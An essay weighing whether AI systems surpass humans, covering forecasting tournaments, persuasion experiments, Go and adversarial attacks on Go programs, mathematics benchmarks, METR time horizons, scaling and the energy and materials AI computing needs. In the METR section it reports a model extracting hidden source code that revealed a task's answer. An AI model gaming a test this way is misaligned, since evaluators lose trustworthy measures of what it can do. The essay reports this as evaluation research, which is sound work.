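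*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the companies that build these systems, urges caution. Drawing level means that the data showed no reliable difference between the AIs and skilled people. The tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict contests, and chance plays a large part in the scores. In the example above, where one forecaster is consistently ten percentage points closer to the truth, it would take more than 300 such questions to clearly distinguish the difference in scores from luck.

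Stories of market profits are even weaker evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A gambler who bet everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of doing about as well, and we hear mainly about the winners.

The successes also don't cover every kind of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these, and experts there thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters.

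Nobody has shown that AI meaningfully outperforms well-equipped human teams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But people and machines may be tied either because both have reached the irreducible error or because machines are still improving and are just now passing human level. If the best AIs' scores level off just above those of the best people over the next few years, that will be strong support for Narayanan and Kapoor. If the AIs' scores keep improving on the same kinds of question, people were not near the limit.

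*Tetlock Among the Machines* gives some reason to expect further improvement. The AIs still can't open some web pages, and they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability. Their main advantage is that they can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, an AI read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. The irreducible error depends on how much a forecaster knows, and this kind of research changes that.

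### Persuasion, and what happened when the AI slowed down

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

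The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
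| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human was, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

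They then slowed the AI down. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI's advantage did not come from being right more often.

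In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This isn't a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they had in mind acts more seriously against one's own interest than giving away part of a pound. But the experiments undermine the idea behind it, at least for written conversation between strangers, because highly skilled and motivated people fell well short of what was possible.

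Persuasion may still be close to a limit, which would come from the person being persuaded. The number of claims had to triple to add about four points, so if the pattern continued, another four points would require more than 100 claims in 15 minutes, and few people would read that many. Hackenburg and colleagues also surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

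### Four meanings of "surpass"

In both forecasting and persuasion, the machines did more work than people in the same time but showed little sign of ideas that people couldn't have had. "Surpass" has several meanings, and each objection applies to only some of them.

| A machine could be | For example | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | It does a week of research in half an hour | Experiments take time; exponentially hard problems absorb extra speed |
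| More numerous | A million copies each work as well as a competent engineer | Some work can't be divided; copies may share the same mistakes and need the same laboratories |
| More reliable | It forgets nothing and checks every step | Trade-offs between kinds of error; chaos and missing data |
| Able to think what no human could | It reaches ideas that nobody could follow, even with unlimited time and paper | Deutsch's universality |

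Kelly's objection to a single scale has little force against the first three, because we can measure speed, number and error rate separately for each task. It matters when someone combines the tasks to claim that a machine is more intelligent overall. In a world with regularities, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't count against any of the four. Deutsch accepts that machines could be faster and have more memory, so he doesn't dispute the first three either. Those three together would be enough for machines to outperform people at much valuable work, even if humans are universal explainers.

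Evidence for the last kind of superiority would be hard to recognise. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a problem about whole numbers, and the proof filled 200 terabytes. A person would need about 250,000 years to read it at normal speed. Each step is simple, so the proof is too long for us but not beyond our kind of understanding. Noam Chomsky has often used the contrasting example of a rat in a maze, which can learn many patterns of turns but will never learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, however long it trains, because it has no concept of a prime. Deutsch thinks no idea is beyond us in the way that primes are beyond the rat. If he is wrong, we might see only that a machine kept getting results whose explanation nobody could follow, and we would have trouble telling whether the explanation was beyond us or just very long.

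## What AI systems have shown so far

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to surround more territory than the other. People have studied it for more than 2,000 years. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the program that had beaten Lee.

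DeepMind also trained a similar network on professional games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, yet AlphaGo Zero could beat it after a day of self-play.

### What Go players had missed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions stayed fairly constant for 66 years and rose after AlphaGo's victories. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became linked to better decisions. For example, teachers had long advised against invading a corner early in the game at a spot called the 3-3 point. Go programs did it constantly, and professionals soon took it up.

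The measured improvement may be somewhat overstated, because players can memorise a program's opening moves, which are then judged by a similar program. But human brains did not change in those few years, so they can't have held professional play at its old level. Players had settled on an inferior way of playing, probably because anyone who tried a single unfamiliar move without knowing how to follow it up would usually lose. This resembles a local optimum in a tradition of play, not in the brain.

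People did not catch up with the Go programs. In 2018 Tencent's Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then one of the top-ranked players, a two-stone head start and still beat him. Some of the remaining gap may come from limits of the brain, since a program can examine thousands of positions before each move.

Superhuman Go programs also have weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to find flaws in KataGo, which plays far above human level. The attacking program learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

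KataGo's developer later trained it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A program can therefore beat every human in ordinary games and still lose positions that people find easy.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of the original problems and published a corrected version in June with 43 problems in Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved about 88 per cent of those 43, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of them.

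Tier 4 allows only a loose comparison with humans, because nobody has tested how many of its problems a single mathematician could solve. Specialists wrote the problems in their own fields, so people can solve each one. The closest test was a 2025 contest on the easier tiers, in which teams of four or five students and experts had four and a half hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19 per cent. A machine that solves nearly all of Tier 4 probably has a wider range than any one mathematician, but it has not gone beyond what mathematicians know collectively.

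Open problems can show whether machines go further than humans have. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each.

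Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and machines had between them solved 17 of the problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

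A machine solved Astra's five problems, which no mathematician had solved. The problems that remain unsolved don't show that machines are worse than people, because people haven't solved them either. If anything, the test puts machines at a disadvantage. Many people had already tried AI on Erdős's problems before Bloom made his selection, so he was choosing from the ones still unsolved. The machines also have to write out every step. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. And $300 would buy only a few hours of a mathematician's time, and hardly anyone could expect to solve such a problem that quickly.

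But we don't know how many hours mathematicians have spent on each conjecture. Some may have stayed open because few people worked on them, so an AI system could solve one without having an ability that people lack.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple computer games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves, and they score better if they need fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. The test therefore compares AI systems with ordinary people, a lower standard than Go professionals or mathematicians.

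ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 0.5 per cent for both models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

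TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

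With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can learn anything a person can, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### How long a task can a machine complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself usually finishes several times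 faster than a person would.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks.

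Long tasks are expensive to test on people. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Models can also cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed one task's expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

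Even an accurate time horizon would be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems find tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

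*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time horizon measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

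### Learning on the job

METR compares AI systems with skilled outsiders. Someone who already knows the project can be much faster, perhaps ten times as fast according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If so, a task that takes an outsider 40 hours would take an experienced employee about 4. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives roughly consistent figures for the company's own research work. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

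Employees differ from outsiders largely because of what they learn on the job. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra's notes carry over from one level to the next within a game, so a machine can learn during a task. No test described here runs long enough to show whether a system improves over months in a job as a new employee does.

Training an AI system still takes far more text than a child hears, but trained systems can now learn some simple things quickly. Astra, for example, learned new games from fewer actions than the median player. The older criticism that machines need far more experience than people is therefore now only partly true.

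### Reliability

A success rate of 50 per cent is enough when someone checks the results and can discard failures, but most jobs require a much higher rate. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. It would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish the task length at which models succeed 99 per cent of the time, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

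AI agents are less reliable on real work than on METR's tests. Naam estimates that they reach 80 per cent success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Other forecasters derive task lengths 33 to 41 times longer from general capability scores. Familiarity with a project would account for a factor of up to ten. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools.

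He also thinks these real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. Whether they are depends on the success rate used to define a horizon. From March to October, the agents' success rate at OpenAI rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so they did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. The agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are eliminating failures on short ones.

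### Open-ended research

AI systems remain weakest at deciding what is worth doing. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

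METR has also compared what people and machines achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under 2. METR estimated that each further improvement of 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the training time by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. The better models were cheaper than people on small budgets, but people achieved more once the budget passed a threshold of at most about $3,300.

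These tests used models older than Astra, and the estimate of human effort is uncertain. Still, extra spending helped people more than it helped the machines, which is relevant to the claim that added resources bring added ability.

### More computing or better methods?

We can measure returns to computing power most precisely for the task of predicting text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula of the form

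error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. If builders divide computing power in the best way between a bigger model and more text, each tenfold increase removes about a third of the avoidable error. Halving it takes between 50 and 90 times as much computing, depending on whether one uses the original fit or a 2024 correction.

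These returns diminish steeply, but progress looks different when measured by time horizons. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five or six months, and time horizons have doubled about as often. By that measure, ability has grown roughly in proportion to computing power, though methods improved at the same time. Genewein and colleagues' two possibilities, slow progress and exponential progress, can therefore both seem true of the same systems, depending on how one measures ability.

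Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given error about every eight months since 2012. This is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2.8 each year, while the actual increase was 4.5-fold a year. On a scale where each doubling counts equally, computing therefore contributed about 60 per cent of the progress and methods, including better data, about 40 per cent.

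Such a division is only rough, because better methods made extra computing power more useful and some of them were worth using only once that power was available. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements on small models and could explain less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows as computing power increases.

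Builders can also spend computing when a model answers, by giving it longer to reason. ARC Prize's results for Astra show what this adds:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 45 points. With the better harness, effort hardly affected the score, and Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning than it had at maximum effort with the Standard harness. On other tasks, written reasoning matters a great deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that without it, Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about a working week in METR's update. The two figures come from different tasks,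 so the ratio between them is only suggestive.

More attempts at a problem also bring diminishing returns. Epoch AI's benchmark run on the Erdős problems cost about $20,000 and solved two. All its attempts cost more than $220,000 and solved five, so 11 times the spending brought two and a half times as many solutions. OpenAI's October release went much further, but the proofs don't show how much of this came from a better model rather than more computing. Epoch AI had already complained that companies disclose little about how they obtain their best mathematical results.

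### Is progress speeding up?

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent rapid growth came from expanding training on checkable answers while it used only a small share of computing. If this training uses 1 per cent of all computing, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The essay therefore predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures do not yet show a slowdown. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that a large expansion of this training, and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, had not produced any very large jumps.

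AI may be speeding up AI research. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside. Its main estimate, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that using AI in research could explain about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

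Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, Anthropic's record is evidence that more resources still bring faster progress, but weaker evidence that AI can replace those resources.

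### Do systems trained on human writing level off at human skill?

A model that learns only by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most common move in each position avoids many of those mistakes. If 25 players independently choose between two moves, and each has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time.

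A majority can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Go professionals shared many of their mistakes, which is probably why the network trained on their games fell behind AlphaGo Zero. To correct shared mistakes, a system needs to learn from an independent result, such as who won the game.

Language models can be trained on problems whose answers can be checked, though this training may do less than it appears to. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that models without this training solved at least as many problems as models with it. A model that finds a solution in 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts. The training in the study mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already find occasionally.

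That finding concerned earlier and smaller models than Astra. The Erdős results show that a model can now produce proofs that nobody had written, so existing human writing is not a firm limit on what models can do in mathematics. The results don't show whether the training gave Astra new methods or made it much more likely to combine familiar ones successfully. That difference matters less to someone who only wants the proof, but it matters a good deal for Deutsch's question about kinds of thinking.

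AI progress has been less consistent on tasks where no program can check the answer. METR found that models were still behind people at designing useful tests and judging arguments. But in the persuasion experiments, AI out-argued elite debaters, so machines can surpass people without an exact score to train on.

### What forecasters expect

METR's report on Anthropic alarmed several people who study risks from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting systems speed it up further. Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors* and now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months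 that kills very many people or ends in the government's overthrow. Mother Jones adds that most people even in this circle think such extreme risks are more likely years than months away.

Forecasters often disagree because they are predicting different things. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) distinguishes a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do every task people do on a computer. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of reaching the first milestone in 2027 is somewhat below half, while Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project thinks it is higher. Neither milestone requires physical work, such as repairing a roof or nursing a patient.

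Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. The researchers answered before any of the systems described above existed, so the dates are now less informative than the gap between them.

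Kokotajlo and Naam disagree about more than definitions. They expect different results from the same agents doing the same research. OpenAI's success rates are a partial test of who is right. If AI research is close to automating itself, agents should soon fail far fewer of the short tasks that researchers give them and complete more of the long ones.

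## What sunlight and the Earth's materials could support

AI systems have improved partly because their builders could buy more computing, which takes electricity, chips and buildings. The popular claim assumes that all of these will be plentiful. The Sun supplies far more energy than people use, and silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but turning sunlight and sand into a working data centre takes a long chain of industries.

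### How much power the Sun could supply

At the Earth's distance, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that directly faces the Sun, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*. The Earth intercepts a disc of this light with a radius of 6,370 kilometres, so it receives

1,360 × π × (6.37 × 10⁶)² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts,

or 170,000 terawatts (TW), where a terawatt is a trillion watts. Clouds and the ground reflect about 31 per cent of it, by the figure in BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*, and most of the rest falls on the sea. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* subtracts the reflected light, the oceans, and the half of the land that is icy, forested or otherwise unsuitable. That leaves roughly 20,000 TW, about a thousand times the energy people use. (The same course notes also give the ratio as 10,000,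 which doesn't follow from their own numbers.)

Solar farms turn only a few per cent of the sunlight that falls on them into electricity, because panels waste most of the light they receive and the rows need gaps between them. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, used satellite images to measure the land that large American solar farms occupy. The median farm with fixed panels averaged about 12.6 watts per square metre over the year, nights included, and the median farm whose panels follow the Sun averaged 11.1. A round figure of 10 allows for cloudier places. At that rate, solar farms on one per cent of the world's land, about 1.5 million square kilometres or roughly the area of Mongolia, would supply 15 TW.

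| | Average power (TW) |
|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 170,000 |
| All human energy use | 20 |
| Solar farms on 1 per cent of land | 15 |
| World electricity generation, 2025 | 3.6 |
| All living human brains | 0.16 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 0.018 |

The figure for brains assumes 8.2 billion people at 20 watts each. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes 155 of those terawatt-hours, an average of 0.018 TW, to centres that focus on AI. It also cites a rival estimate of 788 terawatt-hours for all data centres, which is higher partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Epoch AI's *AI energy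 use* puts AI's power capacity at about 30 gigawatts (0.03 TW) at the end of 2025. That is higher than the 0.018 TW average because capacity grew quickly during the year and sites rarely run at full power.

On the IEA's figures, all the world's data centres used about a third as much power as its brains.

### From watts to minds

If machines could think with as little energy as human brains, which run on 20 watts, 15 TW from solar farms could run 750 billion minds. The actual number depends on how much energy a machine needs to do a given amount of useful thinking, which in turn depends on how we measure thinking.

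Estimates based on counting operations vary hugely. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second needs about 2.2 kilowatts. The table applies this figure to Carlsmith's range of estimates for the operations per second needed to match a brain.

| Operations per second to match a person | Power per machine | Machines on the power AI used in 2025 | Machines on 15 TW |
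|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 22 W | 800 million | 680 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.2 kW | 8 million | 6.8 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 220 kW | 80,000 | 68 million |

In the top row, the world already has enough power for hundreds of millions of artificial thinkers. In the bottom row, solar farms covering an area the size of Mongolia would support fewer artificial thinkers than there are people in Britain. All three rows assume that someone has written software that thinks as well as a person.

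We could instead compare energy per word. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) calculates in *More than MACs* that a person who speaks 200 words a minute with a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia chips typically used less. But the chips are efficient only when they answer many users at once, whereas a brain is efficient with a single conversation. Suppose fetching a model's weights from memory takes 100 units of energy and each word adds 1. A chip that serves one user uses 101 units per word, while a chip that serves a hundred users together uses 2, because they share each fetch.

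The word count also leaves out learning. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so it uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp compares this with the energy for training a small model of 10 billion weights. Training Grok 4 took about 310,000 megawatt-hours, or 14,000 times as much as the 25 years of human life. Builders accept this energy use because any number of copies can then use what the model has learned. Hinton described this exchange of energy for shared knowledge.

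Finished tasks would be a better unit of comparison than words, because the brain uses 6 joules per word whether a person is reciting a shopping list or dictating a proof. According to Our World in Data, the IEA estimates that a request to an AI agent that involves reasoning uses about 50 watt-hours in the graphics chips. Epoch AI estimates that those chips account for about 40 per cent of an AI data centre's power, so the full figure may be nearer 125 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for six hours. The agent therefore uses less energy than a worker's brain if the task would have taken the worker a day, but nearly 40 times as much if it would have taken ten minutes.

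Even this comparison favours the brain, because nobody can employ a brain without the rest of the person. The average resident of the European Union uses about 17,000 watt-hours of electricity a day, counting industry and offices. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that comparisons of energy efficiency are meaningful only if people first agree on what to include. It is also unclear what counts as an AI agent's output. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes a programmer's agent that processed 3.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in eight weeks, mostly by re-reading its working memory. The programmer saw about 0.4 per cent of that text.

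### What is scarce in the ground

Solar panels reach their rated power only in bright sun and produce about a sixth of it on average, so supplying 15 TW would take panels rated at about 90 TW in total. The next table compares the materials these panels would need with what the world mines or makes now. The amounts needed are rough estimates, and the figures for copper and silver reserves come from the US Geological Survey.

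| Material | Needed for 90 TW of today's panels (million tonnes) | World output per year (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purified silicon | 180 | about 2 | effectively unlimited |
| Copper | 270 | 23 | 980 |
| Silver | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.64 |

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight, so its supply is limited by the number of plants that purify it. Copper is a tighter limit. At an industry estimate of 27 tonnes per megawatt, data centres for 15 TW of computing would need about 400 million tonnes of copper on top of what the panels need. Together, the panels and data centres would use nearly 30 years of copper mining at today's rate. However, reserves include only deposits that are currently worth mining, and they grow when prices rise. Aluminium can also replace copper in many cables.

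Silver is the only one of the three whose known reserves would run out. Today's panels use it to carry current off the cell, but manufacturers are already learning to use copper instead. Turning light into electricity doesn't require silver, so panel designs would probably change.

Even common materials can be scarce in pure form. Chip and solar panel makers grow silicon crystals in crucibles of very pure quartz. Deposits this pure are rare, and purifying ordinary quartz to the same standard is expensive. Much of the best quartz comes from a single district, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped the mines for about two weeks in 2024.

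Water is mostly a local problem. The software developer Simon Willison points out that Google used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, about as much as 40 of the 120 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley. Data centres can recycle their cooling water by using more electricity, and a town short of water has good reason to object to one that doesn't.

### What is scarce in factories

At 2 kilowatts per chip, 15 TW would run 7.5 billion chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million in total by late 2025. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print the finest patterns on silicon. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of these firms.

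In 2026 the slowest part of the supply chain is memory. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and the three companies that make it have effectively sold out. Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix, and for ASML's lithography machines. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The industry expects shortages until at least the end of 2027.

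Other parts of the supply chain are less constrained. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging that joins it to processors, but Epoch AI found that they took only about 12 per cent of advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculating. AI companies could get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but outbidding other buyers of high-bandwidth memory would gain them little because AI already uses most of it.

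Electricity is similarly scarce. Generators could produce more of it, but grid connections take years and the IEA reports that gas turbines are in short supply after orders jumped by 70 per cent in 2025. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, nevertheless thinks that American supply will probably keep up, because power is a small part of the cost of AI and AI developers will pay for it. Elon Musk's xAI opened a 140-megawatt site in 122 days by bringing in its own gas turbines, although air pollution rose in nearby neighbourhoods. Ostrovsky also cites an estimate that the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25 per cent, with the cuts made when demand is highest.

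The evidence suggests that memory is currently the tightest limit on computing, while difficulty getting grid connections and turbines is delaying particular sites. Builders are not short of sunlight or silicon ore.

### How fast industry could grow

A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so if manufacturers used all its output to make more panels, the number could double roughly every year. Real growth is slower because panels also require factories and workers, and because people buy panels to power other things. The world installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024. At that pace, reaching 90 TW would take 150 years, far longer than a panel lasts. If installations grew by 25 per cent a year, it would take about 16 years.

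Data centres also run at night. Supplying 15 TW through 14 hours of darkness would take about 200 terawatt-hours of batteries, and the world's factories made little more than one terawatt-hour in 2024. Operators could switch the computers off at night, but then expensive chips would sit idle for 14 hours a day.

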